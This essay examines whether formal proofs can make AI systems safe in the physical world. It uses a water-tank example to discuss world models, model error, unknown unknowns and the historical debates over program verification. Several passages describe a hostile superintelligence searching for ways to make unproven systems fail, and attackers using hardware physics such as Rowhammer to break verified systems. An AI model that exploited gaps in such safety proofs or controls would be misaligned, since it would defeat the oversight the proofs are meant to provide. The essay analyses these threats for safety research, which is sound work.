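# Formalizing the World and Formalizing Mathematics: Model Error, Unknown Possibilities and Imprecise Probability

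## What a proof about numbers and a proof about the world each certify

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a small program can check every step. Mathematicians write such proofs to establish theorems about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects. Engineers also write them to show that an aircraft controller or a medical device will behave safely, which first requires a mathematical description of the aircraft or the patient. The theorem they prove is about that description, and a proof checker cannot determine whether the real aircraft or patient behaves as described.

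The success of several AI safety research programmes depends on how serious that limitation is. Their researchers plan to prove AI systems safe relative to a formal model of the world, and they expect AI to make the models and proofs easy to produce. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the current plan for one such programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency since mid-2024. Fleets of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs, at first for software and later for systems such as energy networks and medical devices.

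### A tank that cannot overflow

A much smaller system shows the difficulty. A 1,000-litre tank starts with 600 litres of water. A pipe adds at most 3 litres a minute, and a drain removes at least 4 litres a minute whenever the tank is not empty. The claim is that the tank never holds more than 600 litres.

Let x be the number of litres in the tank. While x is above zero, at most 3 litres arrive each minute and at least 4 leave, so x falls by at least 1 litre a minute. Suppose x were above 600 at some moment. Since x started at 600 and changes continuously, there was a last earlier moment when it was exactly 600. From then on x was above 600, so the tank was not empty and x was falling the whole time. But x cannot start at 600, only fall, and end above 600, so x never exceeds 600.

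The theorem holds whatever the inflow does below its ceiling, whether it stops, pulses, or follows the commands of an AI system that controls the valve. Computer scientists call this treatment nondeterminism, meaning that the model specifies what a part of the system may do without assigning probabilities.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura's Lean, which first appeared in 2013, has gained more users among mathematicians than any earlier proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

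Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. A person, an automatic search procedure or an AI model finds the proof and hands over a complete record of it. A small program called the kernel then checks the record. Users write in a rich language, which Lean translates into a minimal one for the kernel. *What is the kernel?* explains that this design is meant to make the system more trustworthy, because errors in the large, convenient part should not matter if the small part is sound.

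For the tank, Lean's approval would certify only that the bound of 600 litres follows from the definitions of the level, the inflow limit and the drain limit, together with three standard axioms of Lean's logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for them. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions. The tool builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and can run several independently written kernels on it. The procedure still assumes, among other things, that the logic is sound, that no single bug affects every kernel, and that the trusted person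 wrote the statement correctly.

### Definitions that create their objects

The tank in the theorem is a mathematical object defined by the stated starting level and the two limits, so the limits cannot be wrong about it. Definitions in mathematics generally work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition "stipulative" if it gives a word a meaning with no commitment to how anyone used it before. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then every raimex is rational by definition. A stipulated definition can be useless, or so badly built that nothing satisfies it, but it cannot misdescribe its object, because the definition alone determines what the object is.

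In *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1921) contrasts two views of geometry's axioms. On the older view, they are self-evident truths about straight lines, which everyone already understands. On the modern view, they define points and lines, so nobody needs prior knowledge of either. The propositions of mathematics are then certain but concern nothing outside mathematics: "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality." A statement about rods and rulers requires the further claim that solid bodies fit together as Euclid's figures do, and only experience can support that claim. Einstein gives the example of a rotating frame of reference, in which moving bodies contract and rigid rods stop obeying Euclid's rules. The further claim is false there, although Euclid's theorems remain valid.

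Mathematicians usually start with an idea, though, and a formal definition can fail to capture it. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) reports a case from Isabelle, another proof assistant. An early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about pairs of prime numbers, used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. The formalised theorem held because any claim about all members of an empty set is true.

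Most translation errors are less dramatic. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports the surprising finding that authors in some fields leave conventions unstated. "Fourier transform" may mean an explicit function or a more general object called a distribution, and a "solution" to a differential equation may be an ordinary smooth one or one of several weaker kinds. The printed paper does not always make clear which its author meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) stresses that formal checking does not rule out errors in translating the intended statement into the formal one, so some human review is still needed. It also raises the possibility that someone could subtly corrupt a key definition in Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean proofs rest. AI systems that translate statements into Lean also make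 mistakes, at rates given in a later section.

Still, a reader can compare the formal definition on the page with the idea it is meant to capture, which is in the textbooks and in the reader's own head. Asking whether 7 counts as prime would have exposed the Isabelle mistake at once. Sometimes the comparison can be made by proving a theorem. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by a pair. Mathematicians need two pairs to be equal exactly when their corresponding components are equal, and they can prove that the definition meets this requirement.

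*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* argues that there is no obvious criterion for when a formal sentence adequately restates an informal phrase. Checks can give inductive support for the match but can't prove it. That seems right, and it means that mathematics partly shares the problem of matching a formal model to the world. But the checks need no instruments, and a definition of "prime" that passes them won't become inaccurate over time, as a model of a physical system can.

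### The leaf in the drain

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals for applying formal proof to the world. Each proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves and responds to actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes in that model are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. For the tank, the world model consists of the starting level and the two limits, the specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres, and the verifier is Lean. The proof shows that the level in the model never exceeds 600 litres, which is a stronger result than the specification requires.

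A world model is needed because safety usually concerns outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. It could show that the software sends the command "close" whenever the gauge reads 590, but it would need a description of the valve and the pipe to show that water then stops flowing.

If a leaf blocks the drain while the tank holds 600 litres and the pipe is running at its limit of 3 litres a minute, the remaining 400 litres of capacity fill in about 133 minutes and the tank overflows. The blocked drain violates the proof's assumption that the drain removes at least 4 litres a minute whenever the tank is not empty. The proof is still valid, and Lean would still accept it, because it shows that the level stays at or below 600 litres if that assumption holds.

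Engineers who verify physical systems openly acknowledge that a safety proof carries over to the real machine only so far as the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use the example of a water tank. Its controller reads the level x at least once every ε seconds and may then choose any net inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At the highest permitted rate, the level rises by m − x in ε seconds and reaches m, so the tank in the model never overflows. The guarantee applies to the real system only if that system fits the model.

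Their remedy is a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the system runs and triggers a safe fallback when the two disagree. It would help in the leaf example, because the gauge would show the level rising by 3 litres a minute when it should be falling by at least 1, with about two hours left to close the inlet. But this protection requires a working gauge, a working inlet valve and some limit on how far the real tank can depart from the modelled one. Mitsch and Platzer note that safety guarantees are impossible if the departure can be of any size.

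Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. A tank model without blockages fails that requirement, so the flood does not refute the approach. It does show that the requirement has to be checked outside the verifier, which takes the model as given and cannot test whether it is complete enough. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit with care.

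### Kinds of model error

A parameter error is a wrong number in an equation of the right form. Suppose the drain really removes 3.5 litres a minute instead of 4. The model is wrong, but the tank is still safe because the argument depends only on the drain keeping up with the pipe. If the drain removes only 2.5 litres a minute, the tank can gain half a litre a minute and overflow after 800 minutes. Errors of this kind are the easiest to manage because someone can measure the drain, put a range around the number and redo the proof for the worst value in the range.

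A structural error is an equation of the wrong form, or a missing part or interaction. For example, a tank drains more slowly as the water gets shallower, an effect that Mitsch and Platzer say their flow equation neglects. Suppose the outflow is 4 litres a minute at 600 litres and shrinks with the square root of the level. The simple model implies that the tank will be empty within ten hours, but with the pipe fully open, the level actually settles near 338 litres, where inflow and outflow are both 3 litres a minute. The safety claim still holds, although the prediction about emptying is wrong. A missing interaction could be more serious. If the pipe and the drain both connect to the same storm sewer, heavy rain raises the inflow and backs up the drain at the same time. Even exact measurements on a dry day would not reveal this.

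An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the model's list of outcomes, so it has no probability. The leaf is one for a modeller who never thought of blockages. This differs from judging a blockage unlikely, because the model has no blocked state to assign a probability to. Once somebody thinks of leaves, the modeller can add the blockage to the list, estimate how often it happens, and perhaps fit a grating, but any other missing possibilities will still be missing.

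The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, makes much the same distinctions in its 2017 guidance on reactor risk models, calling them parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. It acknowledges that the first two are not sharply separated, since changing a number can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model. In the tank example, a blocked drain can likewise be written as a drain rate of zero. The NRC also divides completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and omissions that they do not. For a known omission, analysts can run a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item could not matter much. They cannot do this for an omission nobody has noticed, so the NRC relies there on other protections such as safety margins. The tank's margin was its 400 spare litres, which filled in a little over two hours after the leaf blocked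 the drain.

Even a possibility that is on the list may lack a usable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, by calculation or from past records, and "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any other that no such group exists. If a water company runs ten thousand tanks under the same kind of trees, and fallen leaves block 200 of their drains each autumn, the chance of a blockage at any one tank is about 2 percent, an ordinary probability that a proof can carry through to its conclusion. If the worry is that the one factory upstream will be sold and its new owner will pump waste water into the pipe, there are no similar cases to count. This is Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a single probability. Unlike with an unlisted leaf, the modeller has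 thought of the factory sale and lacks only its probability.

Knight did not think the distinction always matters in practice. People facing a one-off decision express their opinion as a probability anyway, and Knight saw no difference in how they would act in an isolated case. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty. One way to do this is with nondeterminism, as with the tank's inflow. Another is with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.

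People hold four views on how deeply the two kinds of proof differ. The first is that formalising the world merely takes more labour and computing power than formalising mathematics. The second is that no amount of either will help, because a proof can only be about a model of the world, not the world itself. The third is that models should include sets of probabilities, and the fourth is that it is enough to state an upper limit on the chance that the model is wrong. Supporters of these views disagree about whether small model errors stay small, whether a model can be complete when some parts are unknown, and whether people change when someone models them. They also disagree about whether anyone can bound possibilities that nobody has listed, and whether wide sets of probabilities can still guide action.

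## The view that the difference is labour and computing power

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the fullest statement of the first view. They hold that people can describe physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to prove theorems about them. In their view, describing a valve takes more work than describing a prime number, and proving anything about it takes more computation, but AI will soon make both easy. Drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips could then run only instructions that come with a proof of safety, and nobody would need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

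### From known laws to cheap proofs

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life. These are the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, and Einstein's general relativity, which covers gravity. Physicists treat both as effective field theories, which specify the range of energies and interaction strengths in which they apply. Once experiments have tested such a theory across a range, physicists have good reason to expect it to stay accurate there. Accelerators have tested the Standard Model up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. Undiscovered particles may well exist, but experiments should already have found any that noticeably affect ordinary matter.

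Carroll limits the claim to one level of description. We can know the laws that atoms obey and still know very little about what large collections of atoms do. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions even the assumption that small-scale facts fix large-scale ones, because the equations that relate the two scales mostly work equally well in both directions. Adlam offers this as a technical possibility, so it is a weak reason to doubt the physics of a water valve.

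The second step of the argument is that engineers don't need to derive a bridge design from the Standard Model, and in practice they don't. Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, attributed much of the scepticism to misunderstandings about how engineering models combine physics with experimental data. In replies to critics that year, Omohundro pointed out that mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers each have their own formal models, design rules and tables of measured properties. An engineer could write the rules for a safe bridge in Lean. The claim that a particular design obeys them would then be a theorem, and anyone could check its proof without trusting the designer.

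Critics answered that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every written rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to build more detailed models.

The third step is to design things so that they are easy to verify. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer who wants a guarantee can build in a time limit. The DNA synthesiser is a more contested example, which critics took to require a proof that a given molecule would never harm a human body. Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That is much easier to prove, though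 the board still has to judge which sequences are harmless. In a more ambitious passage of the 2023 paper, design software will not produce any molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans.

A proof can also avoid predicting what a system does from moment to moment. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation ma = −kx, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. If v is the speed, the energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v(ma + kx), which is zero by the equation above, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This bound holds for ever, and proving it doesn't require calculating where the weight is at any time. The proof about the tank worked similarly. Friction would only drain energy, so the bound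 would still hold, but a passer-by who pushed the weight could move it beyond the bound.

The last step in the argument is that proofs can be found with little labour or computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro describe proving as a search through possible strings of symbols. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but the checker for a proof system called Metamath takes only 300 lines of code. Splitting a proof into parts also shortens the search. If a search over 2²ⁿ candidates breaks into two separate searches over 2ⁿ each, then for n = 20 the work falls from about 1.1 trillion candidates to 2.1 million. In 2023 their best evidence was a program that had proved 82.6 percent of Metamath's theorems. AI systems have since proved far harder ones, so this step looks correct. However, it covers only the search for a proof of a statement that somebody has already written. No comparably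 short program can check whether a model of a valve is accurate.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can protect people from a hostile superintelligence. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a system's safety has no proof, there must be a way to make it fail, and a capable enough AI may find it. The inference holds for a digital circuit with finitely many states and a complete description, but it is weaker for a physical system. If the axioms for the tank omit a grating that keeps leaves out of the drain, there may be no proof of safety, because some tank that fits the axioms can overflow, even though the real tank may be safe.

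### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if somebody managed to build it. Applied to the tank from the previous section, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | A valve controller trained on old records |
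| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the water level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to established scientific models | A system that proposes many accounts of the pipe, drain and weather, including the textbook one |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited | A model of the pipe, drain and leaves that hydraulic engineers have read in full |
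| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A flow model with a proof that connects it to the behaviour of molecules |
| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends "open" after receiving "stop", whatever happens outside |

The models of a single system can be at different levels, strong for its machinery and weaker for the people around it. The tank's central safety claim cannot reach Level 5, because in some possible world someone empties a tanker lorry into the tank.

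Level 4 takes the first view furthest, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it very ambitious. It is attractive because of how it deals with omissions. A hydraulic model can leave out leaves, but the atoms in a leaf obey the same physical laws as the water, and those laws allow a drain to be blocked. A model proven to cover everything physics allows would therefore have to cover blocked drains, even if its builder had never thought of them.

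A sound abstraction is a simpler model with a proof that it allows everything the detailed model allows. For the tank model, a simpler model can have just three states, which are the water-level bands low (up to 300 litres), middle (above 300 and up to 600) and high (above 600). Each minute, the tank may stay in its band or drop to a lower one, but not rise. This abstraction is sound because the water level in the detailed model never rises, so every change it can make matches a move the simple model allows. The tank starts at 600 litres, in the middle band, and no sequence of allowed moves leads to the high band, so the level in the detailed model never exceeds 600 litres. The proof involves checking six moves instead of infinitely many water levels.

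The simple model also allows things that never happen. It lets the tank stay in the middle band for ever, whereas in the detailed model the level falls by at least a litre a minute and leaves that band within 300 minutes. Extra possibilities like this can make a safety proof harder to find, but they cannot make it wrong, as a missing possibility can. If someone deleted the move from middle to low because they had never seen the tank run down, they could prove that the tank always holds more than 300 litres for the fire brigade, even though the level in the detailed model falls to that mark within five hours.

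The formal definition follows the same pattern. Let f be one step of the detailed model, g one step of the simple model, and a the translation from detailed states to simple ones. Any result of taking step f and then translating must also be a possible result of translating first and then taking step g. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for models with probabilistic steps, where it constrains the probabilities of results as well as which results are possible.

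The programmer's model of computer memory is a real example of an unsound abstraction, because it leaves out some of the chip's electrical behaviour. In the model, reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. In dense memory chips, however, reading the same rows many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to extract cryptographic keys. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physics of their hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason to extend proofs down to the physical level.

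### What formalised physics has delivered

Chemists have started to put their theories into Lean. In *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, Bobbin and colleagues formalized the Langmuir theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. The theory assumes identical sites that each hold at most one molecule. If p is the gas pressure and θ the fraction of sites that are full, molecules land at a rate k₁p(1 − θ) and leave at a rate k₂θ. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, which gives θ = Kp/(1 + Kp), with K = k₁/k₂. A chemist does this algebra without stating that k₂ is not zero, but the formal derivation needs that condition. Formalizing the theory in Lean led Bobbin and colleagues to add several mathematical conditions that the original derivations had left out. The formal derivation states every premise, but whether the sites on a real surface, such as charcoal, are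 identical still has to be tested by experiment.

A far larger result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculated with the theory successfully for decades, using approximations, without a proof that one consistent mathematical object lay behind them. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the missing proof as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half the problem, showing that the pure theory, which leaves out quarks, is well defined in the four dimensions of space and time, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) and a Yam News report on the prize problems from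 the same month. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work on which it rests had not received proper credit. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and was still open in late November.

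The proof establishes that something satisfies the theory's axioms, so the theory does not have the fault of the early Isabelle definition of "prime", which no number satisfied. The proof does not establish that the carriers of the strong force behave as the theory describes, or how strong the force is. Physicists learn both from accelerators. A theory can be well defined and still wrong about the world, as Newton's theory of gravity is about the orbit of Mercury. The pure theory does not describe a real nucleus, because real nuclei contain quarks.

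The proof helps somewhat with Level 4, since nobody can prove that a model is a sound abstraction of a theory that lacks an exact definition. But an engineer verifying a valve could start with the equations for nuclei and electrons, which mathematicians made rigorous decades ago, and leave out the strong force.

The equations of fluid flow are closer to an engineer's needs, and their solutions can differ from what real fluids do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported in September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up". Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explained that no real fluid could do this, yet people use the same equations to design aircraft and build climate models. The equations treat water as continuous, so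 they don't describe it at the scale of single molecules.

A sound abstraction may contain extra possibilities such as blow-up. But the equations also leave out the random jostling of molecules, which is a more awkward problem. To make the equations a sound abstraction of molecular physics, someone would have to prove a margin of error for their solutions. Tegmark and Omohundro identify this as a key challenge. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but that somebody has to bound the error of the approximation and turn it into a bound on behaviour. They suggest formalising the whole hierarchy of approximations that physicists use.

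### The freezing point of water

The main question in a 2024 online debate about safety proofs was how reliable that hierarchy is. The test case was whether the freezing point of water follows from the Standard Model.

One participant argued that a simulation of liquid water from the Standard Model alone, with no adjustable numbers and no approximations, would give the measured freezing point, given unlimited computing power. The weak nuclear force causes certain radioactive decays but does not affect how water freezes. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to matter, and the strong force matters only because it makes the nuclei. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, and the theory of how they interact has passed some of the most exact tests in science. Two very different ways of measuring its central constant agree to about one part in a hundred million. A new effect that changed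 how water freezes would almost certainly have affected such measurements too.

A critic replied that nobody can know this, because nobody can do the calculation. Physicists make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and choose them partly by observing how the materials behave. A person who knew quantum field theory thoroughly but had never seen water freeze would not know which forms of ice appear under pressure. If some detail of turbulence conflicted with the Standard Model, physicists might not notice, because nobody knows what the theory implies about turbulence.

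The first participant has the stronger case on the question of principle. The precise tests cover the same particles and forces that act in a glass of water, and the critic named no mechanism that would appear only in bulk matter. But this doesn't help anyone who has to calculate a freezing point or verify a valve, and the first participant conceded that the critic was probably right about formal verification.

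More computing power alone will not close the gap. On an ordinary computer, writing down the full quantum state of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the immense amount of computation Level 4 models require is one of their main obstacles. They propose to build the models in layers, just as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of particles. Cheap AI labour could help a great deal, because each layer needs its own proofs.

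However, two of the layers lack such proofs. Omohundro acknowledged in 2024 that physicists could not yet formally justify, in general, the step from the equations of quantum mechanics to the probabilities of measurements, or the step from colliding particles to the statistical behaviour of a gas. The second step assumes that molecules about to collide are moving independently. Both steps have excellent experimental support, and Omohundro would add the assumptions behind them to the formal model as axioms, while watching for an adversary able to control matter finely enough to violate them. This policy is sensible, but a Level 4 proof would then rest on these assumptions as well as the fundamental laws.

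Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If an AI can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force against anyone who fears such an AI and also thinks the world is unpredictable. But a planner needs only one plan to succeed and can correct it along the way, so a model that is accurate enough for planning may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover everything that might happen.

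### What the laws leave open

Even a perfect account of the laws of physics would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. Physics determines how a cell changes, given where its molecules are and how they are moving, but where they are is a result of billions of years of evolution and of one person's life. Scientists have to infer these initial conditions from observations, and Dalrymple and colleagues call for suitably cautious treatment of the uncertainty, including Knightian uncertainty.

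Likewise, a Level 4 model of the tank would allow for a leaf in the drain, but whether one is there cannot be determined from the laws of physics. A proof that has to hold for every starting arrangement of matter around the tank will fail, because in some of those arrangements a leaf blocks the drain and the tank overflows. The proof will succeed if it covers only arrangements with a clear drain, but then somebody will have to check that the real drain is clear.

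## The view that no proof reaches the world itself

Somebody still has to look at the drain, and supporters of the second view hold that somebody always will, however good the physics and however cheap the labour. A proof connects one mathematical description to another, and only observation can connect a description to a physical thing. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, partly in relation to software that might one day launch nuclear missiles.

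### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted it, because the system was new, the political situation was fairly calm and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether proving the system correct would have prevented the false alarm.

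Smith argued that a proof of correctness cannot show that a program fits the world. Programmers begin with a model of the problem and write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. The proof shows that the program meets the specification. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification will too, and the proof will still succeed. Logicians have an exact theory of how descriptions fit a model, but Smith knew of no theory of how a model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and call their results proofs of "relative consistency".

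A specification can also fail to capture what its writer meant. Smith imagines a program meant to split a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, the program can return 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, it can return −1 and −14. These slips resemble the Isabelle definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. A programmer can find them by trying a few numbers, but finding the problem with the moon required a working radar and a moonrise.

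Smith thought simulation would not have helped much, because people build simulations from the same models. People usually come to trust a program after it has worked for a long time in actual use, and a proof at best adds to that trust. The missile defence system that the United States was planning in 1985 could have had such a trial only in a nuclear war. Smith also doubted that proofs could cover its estimated ten million lines of code, since the largest verified programs then had a few hundred. That doubt is less convincing now, but the point about the moon doesn't depend on the length of the program.

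### Fetzer and the computer scientists

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program in a running computer is a physical cause of physical events, and in Fetzer's view deduction cannot guarantee what it will do.

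Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that Fetzer had misrepresented their field and that its purpose was never to provide an absolute guarantee. One of them, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Her view is very close to Smith's, so the two sides agreed on more than the tone of the letters suggests.

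But some people had made the stronger claim. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" follow, in principle, from its text by pure deduction. The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and a follow-up exchange, traced much of the quarrel to an ambiguity in such statements. Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible if "environment" means a physical machine. But if it means a mathematical model of the machine, the proof is possible and is as useful as the model is accurate. Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for treating a model as identical to what it models.

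Ladkin (2019) argues in *Fetzer* that any program on any computer meets a specification that is true whatever happens. The proof takes one step, so there is at least one absolute guarantee about a physical machine. This refutes Fetzer's claim as worded, but such a specification rules nothing out, so the guarantee is of no use to the owner of a water tank.

Even so, Barwise thought Fetzer was too pessimistic. Usually nobody can prove that a mathematical model fits the world, but experience can justify believing that it does. Models of computers are more trustworthy than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. Barwise worried more about the places where people install computers and the people who use them. Many bugs in released software arise because the designers failed to anticipate a situation, and a user's beliefs and desires are much harder to model than the solar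 system.

### Why a matching prediction proves nothing

Geologists face the same difficulty. In the early 1990s, American officials needed to know whether radioactive waste would stay in place if they buried it at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, and consultants offered them "verified" and "validated" models of groundwater. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) objected to both words. People can verify a claim only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently and know it to be correct. Mathematics offers such systems, but an aquifer is not one, because nobody can measure the rock everywhere and people need further assumptions to interpret what they do measure.

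A model that reproduces past measurements may still be wrong, since a different model might reproduce them equally well. Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose an engineer opens the tank's pipe until its dial reads 3 litres a minute. The water level falls by 1 litre a minute, as the model predicts, because it assumes the drain removes 4. But the dial reads 2 litres a minute too high, and the drain removes only 2 litres a minute. The true flows are 1 in and 2 out, so the level still falls by 1 litre a minute and the engineer can't detect either error from the gauge. If the pipe later delivers a true 3 litres a minute while the tank holds 600 litres, the tank will overflow in less than seven hours.

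Closing the pipe and timing only the drain would expose the mistake. Oreskes and colleagues allow for this kind of progress, which they call confirmation. A model is more likely to be sound when more observations, and more varied ones, agree with it. Confirmation comes in degrees and is never complete. They expect the same to hold for many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

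Their most worrying evidence comes from hydrologists who went back to old groundwater models and compared the forecasts with what had happened. In a review of five such studies, no model had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misconceived the system, and others had failed to anticipate a change in it. Five studies are a small sample, and a safety proof needs less than an accurate forecast. But the models' good match with past data had given little warning of how they would fail.

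### Premises and conclusion

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true.
2. Every useful proof that a physical system is safe assumes that the system behaves as some model describes.
3. Only observation can support that assumption, and no amount of observation makes it certain.
4. So no proof can make it certain that a physical system is safe.

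Each premise seems hard to reject. If an engineer proved the second premise's assumption from a deeper model, as the Level 4 proposal would, the chain of proofs would be longer but would still end in an observation, because physicists learned the laws of physics from experiments.

The argument applies equally to every model of the world, so it cannot help an engineer decide which ones to rely on. It counts as much against predicting the sunrise as against forecasting next year's riots. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares it to Bertrand Russell's question of how anyone knows that the sun will rise tomorrow. Paulson, who created Isabelle and signed one of the letters against Fetzer in 1989, accepts that nobody can show that a model of nature is right. But Newton's laws, though they fail for electrons and black holes, are accurate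 enough to land a person on the moon.

Two results in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) resemble a mathematical proof of this view, but neither concerns the fit between a model and the world. Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. That result is about specifications, and an upper limit of 1,000 litres is not ambiguous. Young also reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that probably no method solves every case quickly. That result is about how long computation takes. Young's own remedy is to use physical limits that hold whatever the software does, but judging whether a physical limit will hold again requires observation.

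### The Mars lander and the DNA synthesiser

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from a 2024 online essay by a critic of guaranteed safe AI. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their tool checked every state that the design could reach and ruled out errors for all permitted inputs. It could not rule out a defective transistor, and it did not cover parachutes or dust. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to programming and software. The critic argued that verification could remove at most that 20 percent.

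If those figures are right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40, which is worthwhile but still far from a safe landing. The example is weaker evidence of what formal methods could ever do, because the engineers did not try to prove anything about the descent. To show that verification has to stop where it did in 2021, the critic needs a separate argument that the rest of the mission is too hard to model.

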